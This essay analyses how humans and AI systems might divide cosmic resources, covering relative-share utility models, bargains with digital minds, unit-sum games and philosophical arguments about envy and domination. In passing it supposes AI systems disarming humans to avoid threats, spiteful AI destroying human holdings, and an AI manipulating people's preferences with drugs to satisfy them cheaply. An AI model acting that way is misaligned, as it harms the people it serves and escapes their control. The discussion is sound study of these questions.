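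Growth can also make a larger share less worth fighting for. Suppose two sides start with half of the resources each and the total then grows a thousandfold. Both have logarithmic utility, and neither cares what the other has. A side that ends with half gains ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A side that ends with 90% gains about 7.5, and one that ends with 10% gains about 5.3. Without growth, a side that went from 50% to 90% would gain 0.6 and the other would lose 1.6. Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) concludes from similar reasoning that a substantial share of the gains matters more than a larger share of the total. Drexler thinks the logarithm may exaggerate the appeal of a larger share, because he expects most people to be much more eager to double an income of $100,000 than to get $200 million instead of $100 million.

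Someone who cares only about her share of resources gains nothing when the total grows a thousandfold, so she has as much reason as before to fight for 90%. Drexler accepts that the desire for status limits his argument, but he thinks abundance helps somewhat because everyone could live well despite large differences in wealth. He considers the desire for power over others a more serious problem.

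### Repairing the target

One possible fix is to set a floor on the amount humans hold and to pursue share only once they have reached it. Which outcome this rule favors depends mainly on the floor. Suppose humans hold all 1,000 units in world 1 and 10,000 out of a million in world 2. A floor of 5,000 rules out world 1. With a floor of 500, both worlds are acceptable, so the rule favors world 1, where humans have the larger share. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a small fraction of the resources in space could produce a nearly ideal future by the standards of people whose wants are easy to satisfy. If they are right, a fairly high floor would secure almost everything such people want, leaving little reason to pursue share as well.

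A floor doesn't solve the problem of destruction. In the example, humans hold 1 unit both before and after the war, so if that was enough before, it is enough afterwards. To address this, one could add a ban on raising humanity's share by destroying what others have.

It is hard to define what a ban on destruction should cover. Suppose people may not bomb 90 units' worth of AI-owned factories but may refuse permission to build them. Bombing and refusing permission would both leave the AI systems with 9 units. But if refusing permission also counts as destruction, people may not limit the growth of AI systems even when they have good safety reasons. A strict ban would also protect missiles that an AI system had aimed at a city. An exception for self-defence seems reasonable, but it would give anyone who wanted to destroy a rival's property a reason to call it a weapon.

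Another approach is to value both the amount and the share. Give the share a weight of δ and the amount a weight of 1 − δ. Since *s* = *A*/*R*, the value of an outcome is

(1 − δ) ln *A* + δ ln *s* = ln *A* − δ ln *R*.

This deals with the growth counterexample for most people. If humans go from 1 unit to 2 while AI systems go from 99 to 297, the value changes by ln 2 − δ ln 2.99, which is a gain for anyone whose δ is below about 0.63.

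Proportional share can rise because resources are destroyed. If war cuts the total from 100 units to 10 and humans keep their 1 unit, the value rises by δ ln 10, which is positive for anyone who gives share any weight. Someone with a δ of 0.3 would accept humans losing about half of their unit if the AI systems lost 90. Philosophers call it levelling down when someone's relative position improves only because others have become worse off, and they disagree about whether this has any value. A target that gives weight to share counts it as an improvement unless a separate rule excludes it.

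One can avoid both counterexamples by measuring humanity's share of all the resources that anyone could ever reach, instead of the resources that exist at the moment. If that total is 100 units, humans with 1 unit have 1% both before and after the war, and they have 2% once their holdings double, however fast AI systems grow. Christiano's hope fits this reading, since it concerned 99% of the universe's resources and not 99% of whatever survived a conflict. But with a fixed total, humanity's share is only the absolute amount in different units. It no longer compares humans with anyone, because a galaxy that humans don't own reduces their share by the same amount whether it is empty or belongs to a rival.

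## What do relative values do to a bargain between humans and AIs?

In a civilisation that could reach billions of stars, even a very small share of all resources would be enormous. Bostrom and Shulman think this allows for a bargain between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would gain far more welfare from each unit of resources than any human could. Such minds might need fewer resources to stay alive, live through more experience in the same time, or enjoy things more intensely. Their earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), compares three policies.

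| Policy | Humans get | Super-beneficiaries get | Value to a total utilitarian | Value to an ordinary human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Far below the best | The best |
| B | 0% | 100% | The best | Far below the best |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% of the best | Perhaps over 90% of the best |

A total utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of welfare, whoever has it, and so loses almost nothing by accepting C instead of B. Ordinary people also lose little by accepting C instead of A, if the estimate in the last column is right. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think it attractive to make A and B less likely if that makes C more likely. This would hedge against moral error, and it might also be the deal that two sides with some power over each other would reach.

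### Where the 90% comes from

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post written for Arb Research, criticizes the paper for not explaining how it arrives at 90%. Presumably the idea is that resources matter less to people once everyone has a very high standard of living, but the figure depends on how quickly the value of extra resources falls.

Suppose satisfaction follows the logarithm of resources, as in the earlier models, and is zero at humanity's present wealth. Each tenfold increase in resources then adds one unit of satisfaction. Humans get a ten-thousandth as much under C as under A, so C gives them four fewer units of satisfaction. C is 90% as good as A only if A gives them forty units, which requires 10⁴⁰ times humanity's present wealth.

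Suppose instead that satisfaction levels off, so that humans who hold *c* units have a satisfaction of *c*/(1 + *c*). This is one half when *c* is 1 and never exceeds 1. If the total is 90,000 units, humans get 9 units under C and have a satisfaction of 0.9, compared with almost exactly 1 under A. So the 90% is plausible if human wants can be almost fully met, and much less plausible if each tenfold increase in resources keeps adding as much satisfaction as the last. The Arb Research post points out that Bostrom himself once suggested that a very advanced society might invent new, expensive ways for humans to reach very high well-being.

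Bostrom and Shulman also consider how much humanity should get at a minimum. They say that one could make a plausible case for each of three levels, though a weaker case for each than for the one before:

1. Everyone has access to at least a fantastically good life.
2. Everyone has at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe.
3. Existing humanity controls a significant fraction of accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%, with a broad distribution.

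For eight billion people, the second level comes to 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of what C gives them. The third level, 10%, is a thousand times what C gives them. Bostrom and Shulman don't base the 10% on a desire for relative standing, but someone with that desire might hope it was enough.

### Adding a weight on share

The 90% counts only what humans have. Suppose a person also cares about humanity's share of resources relative to AIs. Let α be the weight she puts on that share, with the remaining 1 − α on the absolute value of what humans hold. Score both from 0 to 1, so that A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 0. Policy C is then worth

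0.9(1 − α) + 0.0001α.

The table compares it with two larger shares, using the curve that levels off. On that curve, the absolute value of a share of 10% or more is close enough to 1 to be treated as 1.

| Weight on share, α | Policy C (0.01%) | Humans get 10% | Humans get 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

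With α at 0.5, policy C is worth less than half as much as A, even though humans are extremely rich under both. Raising humanity's share to 10% adds only about 0.1. To reach 0.9, she would need humans to have 80% of everything, which would leave little of the compromise.

These figures assume that each percentage point of share is worth the same. If she cared about the square root of the share instead, 10% would be worth about 0.66 to her and C about 0.46. The 10% suggestion is therefore more useful to people who badly want humanity to have a visible place in the universe than to people who want humanity to own as much of it as possible.

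The weight on share, α, also affects when people should accept C instead of fighting for everything. Suppose that without an agreement, humans get A with probability *p* and otherwise get B. They do better to accept C if *p* is below C's value to them, which is 90% when α is 0, 72% when it is 0.2 and 45% when it is 0.5. Super-beneficiaries that value every unit of resources equally should accept C if *p* is above 0.01%. When α is 0.5, both sides therefore gain from C if *p* is between 0.01% and 45%. When α is 1, humans should accept only if *p* is below 0.01%, so both sides can't gain at any value of *p*.

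Studies suggest values of 0.2 to 0.5 for γ, the degree of positionality among humans, but those values shouldn't be used for α. The studies concern comparisons with other people, and experiments have found little envy of machines, though rivalry between groups gives some reason to think α could be above zero. The degree of positionality also concerns only a small increase in resources, while α is a weight on whole outcomes. On the curve that levels off, someone with an α of 0.2 has a degree of positionality of about 0.0003 when humans hold 0.01% of resources, because a little more still greatly improves their living standards. When humans hold 10%, that person's degree is above 0.99, because more resources can improve almost nothing except humanity's standing. Even a small α could therefore make very rich people fight over shares.

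### If both sides care only about share

Now suppose that humans and AIs both have an α of 1. Their shares always add up to 100%, so they are playing a unit-sum game. Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* proves what a coalition can secure in such a game. Each player chooses an action, and together these actions determine each player's share, which is never negative. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares.

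In a game with 100 players, 75 are human and 25 are AIs that toss a coin to decide whether they will all mine in the north or all mine in the south. The humans can divide into three teams of 25, and each team can do the same with its own coin. The four teams are then interchangeable, so each expects a quarter of the total, and the humans together expect 75%. The humans don't need to coordinate any better than the AIs do, since each human team is the same size as the AI team. In general, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption extends this reasoning to the real world.

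The theorem guarantees only a half to a coalition with more than a half but less than two thirds of the players, such as one with 60%. One commenter pointed to games in which coalitions with almost two thirds of the players can get no more than a half.

A minority has no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's examples, each player picks one of *k* actions, and everyone who picked the most popular one shares the whole prize. A majority can choose an action at random and have all its members pick it, so an outsider guesses it with probability 1/*k*. With 1,000 actions, the majority expects at least 99.9% of the prize. Under policy C, humans would be a tiny minority by resources, so Taylor's theorem doesn't guarantee that they would keep their 0.01%.

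Taylor also doubts that copying is always possible. The coalition has to know its rivals' policy, and the best way to gather resources depends on location. For example, a plan to mine the nearest asteroid doesn't help a coalition with no asteroid nearby.

Caring only about share makes the game unit-sum, but it also removes the gains from trade. If two sides with 50 units each agree on a project that gives each 50 more, their shares are still 50%, and neither has gained anything it values. If the project would give one side 60 and the other 50, the second side should refuse because its share would fall.

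In *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation*, Tyssedal (2024) studies a milder version of this problem. Two hunters can each choose to hunt a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The table gives the first hunter's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 10, 10 | 0, 4 |
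| First hunts hare | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

If the two hunters care only about how much meat they get, each should hunt stag as long as the other does. Tyssedal then assumes that they care first about being ahead and second about meat. Each now prefers to hunt hare while the other hunts stag, because getting 4 to the other's 0 puts him ahead, while getting 10 each doesn't. Hunting hare is best for each hunter whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 instead of 10.

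Assuming that rank always comes first is a strong assumption, as Tyssedal says. Suppose instead that a hunter's utility is his own meat plus β times his lead. Deserting the other hunter is then worth 4 + 4β, which is more than the 10 he gets by cooperating only if β is above 1.5. That corresponds to a degree of positionality of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The highest plausible degree for comparisons between people is about 0.5, and in the games people played with machines it was at most 0.11. Moderate relative values would therefore not give either hunter a reason to break this agreement.

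Relative values might help the weaker side. Tyssedal considers two players who start out equal and must both agree before they can share a larger prize. If the less skilled player would rather have nothing extra than fall behind, the more skilled player has to offer him half. Humans could hold out for more than 0.01% in the same way, but only while AI systems needed their consent. Once AI systems could go ahead without them, holding out would leave humans with only what they already had.

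### Why real conflicts are not unit-sum

Most conflicts can destroy things that both sides value, so the payoffs don't add up to a constant. Wei Dai invented a game to show how this can put a more altruistic player at a disadvantage. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that at most one can win. A prefers to win but also likes it if B wins, while B cares only about winning.

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Sum |
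|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a dangerous button, pass or surrender. If A presses, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B has the same three options and a 60% chance of winning by pressing. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

We can work out their choices by starting with B's turn. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press. Knowing this, A expects 1.8 from pressing, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders. A has the same kind of button as B and can use it first, but would do worse by copying B's strategy because A minds a catastrophe more than losing to B.

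If both players care only about standing, a win can be valued at 1, a loss to the other player at 0, and a catastrophe at ½ for each, since it leaves them level. The payoffs now always add up to one. On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8, so B would press. A expects 0.8 from pressing, 0.2 from passing and nothing from surrendering, so A presses at once. Relative values remove A's weakness as a bargainer, but they also raise the players' chance of losing everything from zero to 40%.

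Dai applied a similar idea to settling space. Two players each own half of one galaxy and can burn some of it to compete for a second. Each wins a part of the second galaxy in proportion to what it burns. If player A burns *a* and player B burns *b*, A ends up with

0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If both want as many resources as possible, each burns 0.25. If both want only the larger share, they burn everything they own, because burning a unit also shrinks the total, so the player loses less in share than in resources.

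| | Each burns | Each ends with | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree not to race | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Each wants more resources | 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Each wants only a larger share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

An agreement not to race would give each player a third more resources but leave their share at 50%. Players therefore have a strong reason to agree if they want resources, and no reason to if they care only about their share.

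It is unclear how well the model describes real space travel. Another participant in the discussion thought a civilisation could launch a vast number of probes at close to the maximum possible speed with a tiny fraction of its resources, so burning more would gain it little. Dai replied that the civilisation could still send more ships, and that a war might destroy large parts of the universe's resources even if the race wasted few.

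### If only humans care about share

AI systems might not care about standing and might want resources only for what they can do with them. Then, as in the earlier example of a war, humans who care about their share would gain from destroying AI resources, but the AI systems would gain nothing merely from humans losing resources.

Suppose humans hold 1 of 100 units and could spend 0.2 units on sabotage that would destroy 50 of the AI systems' 99. Humans would then hold 0.8 of the remaining 49.8 units, raising their share from 1% to 1.6%. Someone who cared only about share would be willing to carry out the sabotage, but someone who cared only about living standards would lose by it, so the AI systems could ignore her threats.

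A deal is still possible. If the AI systems hand over 1 unit to prevent the sabotage, humans have 2% of the total and the AI systems keep 98 units instead of 49. Both sides prefer this to the attack. But the AI systems would be giving in to a threat, and if they foresaw such demands, they would have a reason to disarm humans before making any agreement. Forethought warns that even a small risk of someone carrying out threats could greatly reduce the expected value of a future in which groups bargain with one another. Its example is a person who extorts resources from an animal lover by threatening to mistreat animals.

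Wanting a larger share is close to spite, which *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines as a preference for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. The difference is that a person who wants humanity to lead would like AI systems to have less even if the systems didn't mind the loss, whereas a spiteful person would want them to mind. Either attitude can make an attack worthwhile even when it brings the attacker no material gain. Macé and colleagues think spite in AI systems could lead to catastrophic conflict. Developers have a similar reason not to build AI systems that care about being ahead of humans, since an AI system with 99% of all resources could raise its share to 100% by destroying what people have.

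This makes policy C harder to maintain. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* says the main difficulty is preventing either side from trampling the other after the division. Its suggestions include creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. People with a high α would not be contented, because they would have accepted their 0.01% only because they expected to do worse by refusing. They would want to reopen the agreement whenever their chances improved.

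### Could AIs concede standing cheaply?

Trade works best when the two sides want different things. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because the owners would rather have his money. Two people who want to use the same resources to worship different gods have much less to offer each other. The same is true of humans and AIs if both want to be ahead of the other. If only humans want to be ahead, AIs might give up that position for something they value more, as the coin owners do.

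AI systems indifferent to status could give humans first place in ceremonies, the highest offices, or formal ownership of planets that the AI systems kept using. The British monarch ranks above the prime minister on every state occasion but has far less power. AI systems that cared only about energy and computing power would give up almost nothing they valued by granting humans a similar rank.

How much this would help depends on what people want when they want standing. Suppose symbols can fully satisfy a fraction σ of a person's concern for share. Policy C with symbolic concessions is then worth

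0.9(1 − α) + α(σ + 0.0001(1 − σ)).

For someone with α at 0.5, the value of C rises from 0.45 to 0.70 if σ is 0.5, and to 0.95 if σ is 1. The last figure is higher than the 0.90 that C is worth to someone who doesn't care about standing, because standing is half of what the first person wants, and a σ of 1 satisfies that half completely.

Dividing resources by location could also help humans and AIs reach a bargain. Forethought describes a settlement in which people with ordinary values get the Milky Way, and total utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach. Humans would own everything they could see with the naked eye on most nights, though they might hold less than a billionth of all the resources within reach. Someone who judged humanity's standing by what it held nearby would be satisfied, and AI systems that didn't care where their resources were would give up very little.

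σ may not be large. People who knew that AI systems did not care about rank might find the honour empty, as a chess player takes little pride in a game her opponent let her win. Veblen thought that esteem followed wealth, and humans would still be visibly poorer than AI systems.

Formal ownership also raises a harder problem. If humans could use their title to a planet to evict the AI systems that ran it, the AI systems would want a lot in return for granting it. They would lose nothing by granting a title that humans could never enforce, but people who wanted humanity to have real control over the planet would not accept that as a substitute.

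## Should a wish to stand above others count in deciding what AI serves?

In a bargain, each side has to take the other's wishes as they are, because the other can refuse. But people who design an AI to serve humanity can have it ignore some wishes, however strongly held. Suppose such an AI has to recommend who should get a distant galaxy. Maria has no use for the galaxy, but she doesn't want AI systems to have it, because they would then own more than humanity does. Should her wish count?

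### The case for leaving such wishes out

The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who thought that policy should maximize the total satisfaction of people's preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), he defended "preference autonomy", the principle that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for her. Yet he left "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" out of the total. He thought that our obligations to other people come from general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt someone else out of ill will. Harsanyi still counted an envious man as a member of the moral community and excluded only his envy.

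Harsanyi's view rules out Maria's wish if it comes from resentment of AI systems. It is less clear whether her wish should count if she bears them no ill will and simply wants humanity to lead. Harsanyi thought moral philosophy needed a general theory of which interests are legitimate, but he did not offer one.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a personal preference, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an external preference about what other people should get (Chang, 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*). For example, a white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences. Maria's wish about the galaxy is external, because she doesn't want the galaxy for herself.

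Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, argued that utilitarianism is attractive because it weighs everyone's preferences on the same scale. In his example, many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If the government counts their wish, Sarah gets more than others, much as if the constitution had given her preferences double weight. The same reasoning applies to a Nazi's wish that Jews should have less, though that wish comes from hatred rather than love. Dworkin thought a utilitarian who counted such wishes would help carry out a theory that utilitarianism has to reject.

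H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that ignoring Sarah's admirers undercounts them. Dworkin replied that preferences differ from votes. Someone who votes for Sarah has used up his vote, but someone who reports an extra preference to a utilitarian doesn't weaken his other preferences, so those still count in full if the utilitarian ignores the extra one.

Chang thinks Dworkin went too far in calling it a contradiction to count external preferences. A utilitarian can believe that the Nazi is wrong and still count his disappointment. Some utilitarians hold that every satisfaction counts for something, whatever its source. Chang would exclude external preferences because they conflict with equal concern for everyone, but keep personal preferences that rest on moral views, such as an environmentalist's wish to spend her time recycling. Similarly, if Maria refuses to live in a city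 run by AI systems because she hates being outranked, her refusal counts, since it concerns her own life.

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a utilitarianism without exclusions. He thought that malicious wishes would never in practice be strong enough to outweigh the suffering they caused. Chang answers that they needn't be strong if enough people have them. If *N* individuals each gain *g* from keeping *M* others down, and each of the others loses *l*, a utilitarian who counts everything has to approve when

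*N* × *g* > *M* × *l*.

AI systems are easy to copy, so they could reach numbers that may seem fantastic for humans. Suppose each of 8 billion people would lose 1,000 units of welfare from permanent subordination, and each copy of an AI would gain a thousandth of a unit from ranking above them. The copies' total gain would exceed the total human loss once there were more than a million copies for each person. People therefore have a selfish reason to support a rule against counting wishes to rank above others, even if it also excludes some of their own.

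In the logarithmic model, *u* = ln *c* − γ ln *ĉ*, the second term depends on what others consume. If that term represents only a wish that they should have less, excluding it leaves ln *c*. For someone who compares herself with AI systems and has a γ of 0.5, the exclusion turns the move from world 1 to world 2 from a loss of 1.15 into a gain of 2.30. With the exclusion, everyone else also gains 2.30, whatever their γ.

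Hart's complaint would be fair if an AI used the model's other form, (1 − γ) ln *c* + γ ln(*c*/*ĉ*), and excluded the whole second term because it concerns standing. That would leave (1 − γ) ln *c*, so doubling the consumption of someone with a γ of 0.5 would count half as much as doubling that of someone indifferent to status. Excluding only −γ ln *ĉ* fits Dworkin's reply, because the status-conscious person's wish for more consumption keeps its full weight.

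### Levelling down

Another objection to valuing relative position comes from Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1991), which examines the belief that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. As Lang explains in *Levelling down revisited*, this belief seems to imply that restoring equality by any means removes what was bad about the inequality. Making the better off worse off would then be an improvement in one way, even if nobody gained. The war in the earlier example, which merely destroyed AI systems' wealth, would be an improvement in the same way.

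Egalitarians often reply that levelling down is still worse overall because the losses outweigh the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) argued that this reply is not enough, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts can make an outcome better. On his view, if a theory implausibly claims that an outcome is better in one respect, that counts against the theory even if its overall verdict is sensible.

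This objection works well against someone who thinks a high human share is good even if it benefits no one, but less well against Maria, because the war gives her something she wants. If satisfying a preference is a benefit, levelling down is better for her. Showing that her wish shouldn't count also requires an argument like Harsanyi's or Dworkin's.

Levelling down can also benefit people who have no wish to outrank anybody, which Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift studied in their work on positional goods. Suppose a firm has one vacancy and hires whoever has the best degree. Ines would have got the job, but a rival earns a better degree. Ines knows as much as before, but her degree is now worth less to her and she loses the salary. Levelling her rival's degree down to match hers would give her a chance of getting that salary back.

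*Priority and Position* quotes Brighouse and Swift, who conclude, much as Hirsch did, that growth in the total amount of such a good doesn't reliably help the worse off. Cass notes that some philosophers think this gives a reason to reduce inequality even to people who don't value equality itself and want only to help the worst off or bring everyone up to an adequate level. However, if Ines's rival for a job is a surgeon, making the rival less qualified helps Ines get the job but harms the patients.

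Ines wants the salary for herself, so her preference is personal in Dworkin's sense. An AI that ignored external preferences should therefore still count her loss, just as it should count the loss to a tenant whom AI systems outbid for land. To tell whether people want standing itself or something it brings, one can ask whether they would still object if they got the job but their rival kept the better degree. Ines would not object, but someone who wanted to be the best-qualified person in town would.

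Parfit's alternative to valuing equality was the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compared being worse off to being at high altitude, where people would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. On the priority view, a person in world 2 has a weaker claim to help than she had in world 1, because she is ten times richer, and the AI systems' 990,000 units don't affect her claim. The view would still favour giving a spare unit to her instead of to a better-off AI, if both would gain equally from it.

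### Envy that people can't help

Harsanyi excluded envy for the sake of the people envied. Although this ignores what some people really want, it isn't paternalistic in the usual sense of overriding a person's wishes for her own good. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, the classic attack on paternalism, defends absolute independence only in matters that concern oneself, which do not include how much someone else owns.

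This answer assumes that AI systems have experiences or interests. If they have neither, granting Maria's wish hurts only humans who could have benefited from the galaxy. Her wish would then be more like a wish to keep a mountain free of buildings, which planners often take into account. The case for excluding her wish therefore becomes stronger as AI systems' own moral claims become more plausible.

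In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described envy as hostility toward people who are better off, strong enough that a person would give something up to take away their advantage. He assumed that people choosing principles of justice would not be moved by it. But he called envy excusable when others are so much better off that it wounds someone's self-respect, and nobody could reasonably expect her to feel differently.

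Rawls thought that envy becomes likely when people lack confidence in their own worth, when they are repeatedly reminded in humiliating ways that others are better off, and when they see no constructive way to improve their position. A world with advanced AI could easily meet all these conditions. An AI might do a woman's old job better than she ever did, she might have to deal with it every day, and no amount of study would let her catch up.

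However, excusable envy doesn't necessarily justify a large share of resources. Rawls held that self-respect in a just society rests on everyone's publicly recognised equal rights and liberties, not on their share of income. If he was right, secure citizenship might do more for Maria's self-respect than keeping AI systems away from a distant galaxy.

Robert Nozick doubted that equal rights could give people self-esteem. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a man in an isolated village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else can sink only one. The man thinks he is very good until a professional star arrives. Nozick concluded that people have no standard for doing something well apart from how others do it. If so, a person's wish to compare well is part of wanting to think well of herself, and it would be harsh to dismiss it as malice.

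But Nozick also pointed out that people don't gain self-esteem from abilities that nearly all humans share, such as speech, even though other animals lack them. This counts against giving humanity a large share to support self-esteem. A superior AI might hurt someone's pride as the professional hurt the villager's, but if humanity owned 99% of everything, every human would share that lead, so few would feel special because of it.

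### Being above and not being below

The wish to be above others differs from the wish not to be below them. If two people each want no less than the other, equal shares satisfy both, but if each wants more than the other, no division does. An AI that gave everyone equal concern could therefore try to satisfy everyone's wish not to be below others, but it could grant one person's wish to be above others only by denying someone else's.

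If AI excluded only the wish to stand above others, it might ignore little of what people care about, since staff in the California experiment minded being behind but seemed to get nothing from being ahead. The wish not to be below others still needs limits, because people could satisfy it by destroying whatever others have beyond what they have themselves.

A principle of equal shares does not support giving humanity 99% of resources. If humanity and AI systems count as two equal sides, each gets half. If every individual counts separately, humanity's total share would be about 0.1% in a world of 8 billion humans and 8 trillion AIs.

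Even an equal division would be hard to define, because humans and AIs have different needs. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers a case where the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If a human and a digital mind received equal energy, the digital mind would live 120 months for each month the human lived. Equal lifespans would require giving the human 120 times as much energy, which the digital mind could reasonably see as unfair.

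### Domination and inferiority

People can object to being below others without envying them. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will. A slave with a kind master may get everything he wants, but he is unfree because he gets it only while the master stays kind. Pettit calls freedom from such power "non-domination".

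Humanity's share of wealth is a poor guide to whether anyone is dominated. People in world 2 might be in the slave's position, however rich they were. AI systems that could seize their property would dominate them even if there was almost no chance of a seizure, so their complaint would be different from a fear of attack.

| Arrangement | Humanity's share | Can AI systems interfere with humans at will? | Can humans interfere with AI systems at will? |
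|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems control the army | 90% | Yes | No |
| Humans can switch off any AI | 90% | No | Yes |
| AI systems pay humans an income and can cancel it | 1% | Yes | No |
| Each side can veto changes to its own rights | 1% | No | No |

Pettit discussed two ways to prevent domination. People can have roughly equal power, so that each can resist the others, or a constitution can stop anyone from interfering at will. The veto in the last row is a constitutional protection, provided that neither side can ignore it. Pettit didn't think non-domination required equal wealth, but someone who would starve without another's help is easy to dominate, so his view also supports a minimum income that nobody can withdraw at will.

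A human veto would need limits. If humans could veto anything AI systems did, and those systems had interests of their own, humans would dominate them. A veto over changes to human rights, human property and the laws that govern both humans and AI systems would be easier to justify.

Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) starts from the idea that people object to being set beneath another person through unequal power, authority or regard. Having to obey a manager is less objectionable if the manager's authority is limited to work and both have an equal say in the laws that govern the workplace.

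On this view, a difference in wealth matters when it sets one person above another. If a hermit on a distant planet owned a thousand galaxies, nobody on Earth would have to obey or defer to him. But an AI system that owned only a small town might be able to decide who could live and work there. This objection to inequality supports an equal say in shared decisions, but it doesn't entitle anyone to stand above others. People could have an equal say with 1% of resources and lack one with 90%.

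Kolodny's account is about relations between persons, so it may not apply to every AI system. A thermostat controls the temperature of a house without being anyone's superior. If AI systems are only machines, people who lose control to them may lose something important, but they do not become anyone's inferiors.

### If AI systems have claims of their own

Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. On this view, if a human's wish to rank first counts, so does the same wish in an AI with the same functionality and conscious experience. Equally strong wishes from one human and one such AI would cancel out, but if there were many copies of the AI for each human, the AIs' wishes would outweigh the humans'.

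Giving everyone an equal say in politics raises a similar problem. If every copy of a digital mind had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win elections. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that people who could duplicate themselves might have to share one vote with their duplicates, and that such a rule would be acceptable for digital minds if it would be acceptable for humans.

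Equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. Parents may give their own children priority without thinking that other children matter less. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers whether humans could favour their own species in a similar way, and whether this would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. A more defensible rule might favour members of one's own community, but that community could include AI systems that work as advisers or personal assistants.

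Even if some partiality is justified, it doesn't follow that Maria's wish should count. A father may buy his daughter a violin before he helps a stranger's child, but his partiality gives him no reason to break the other child's violin. Partiality could justify giving the galaxy to humans who would benefit from it, but leaving it empty so that AI systems can't have it could be justified only by counting the wish that others have less.

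Designers could avoid some of this conflict by creating AI systems that don't care about rank. Bostrom and Shulman recommend creating minds whose preferences don't clash strongly with those of existing people, and they don't think it is generally wrong to design an AI's motives. But they warn that consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, or when an unusually compliant AI can copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. Pettit's slave shows why contentment may not be enough. If AI systems have interests and humans can interfere with them at will, humans dominate them even if the AI systems are happy to rank second.

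### Changing the wish or meeting it another way

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls pleasure from relative status or power over others "structurally scarce". Human pleasures evolved because they encouraged reproduction, not because they made people happy, and boredom and tolerance limit them. Designers could build digital minds without these limits, whose enjoyment didn't depend on anyone else ranking lower. Getting humans to stop caring about rank would be harder, because it might require brain surgery or powerful drugs, and a radical change might destroy a person's identity or other things people value in human nature.

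A smaller change might be worthwhile. Suppose a drug could lower Tom's γ from 0.5 to 0. If he compares himself with AI systems, the drug would turn a move from world 1 to world 2 from a loss into a gain for him. He might welcome this, since envy is unpleasant and he would have ten times as many units to use in world 2.

However, an AI rewarded for satisfying people's preferences would have a reason to press the drug on everyone, because removing a wish may take far fewer resources than granting it. Tom's satisfaction after taking the drug would not show that he had been right to take it. Bostrom and Shulman worry about such changes because people may fail to foresee the drawbacks and then no longer want to undo the change. They suggest stronger standards of consent and, for digital minds, letting an earlier saved version approve or veto a change after seeing its effects. Nobody can restore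 an earlier version of Tom, but he could start with a dose that wears off and then decide again.

Virtual worlds might satisfy some status wishes without changing anyone's mind. Each person could be the champion of her own world. It would be cruel to create rivals for her amusement if defeat would hurt them, but they could be characters without feelings. Bostrom and Shulman also think well-off digital actors could play characters who suffer, so such actors might play defeated rivals too. A virtual world could satisfy someone who wants the experience of winning, but not Maria, who wants humanity to own more in the real world.

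### Actual and idealised preferences

An AI might serve people's current preferences or those they would have after careful thought. Harsanyi called these "manifest" and "true" preferences. A person's true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a good state of mind for making a choice. Harsanyi thought social policy should aim at true preferences, because people's actual choices may rest on mistakes or strong passing emotions.

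Some wishes for standing would disappear under this test. For example, Maria may believe that people must be poorer whenever AI systems are richer, much as participants in the American trade survey misjudged their own country's gains. She may lose interest in the galaxy once she understands that people needn't be poorer.

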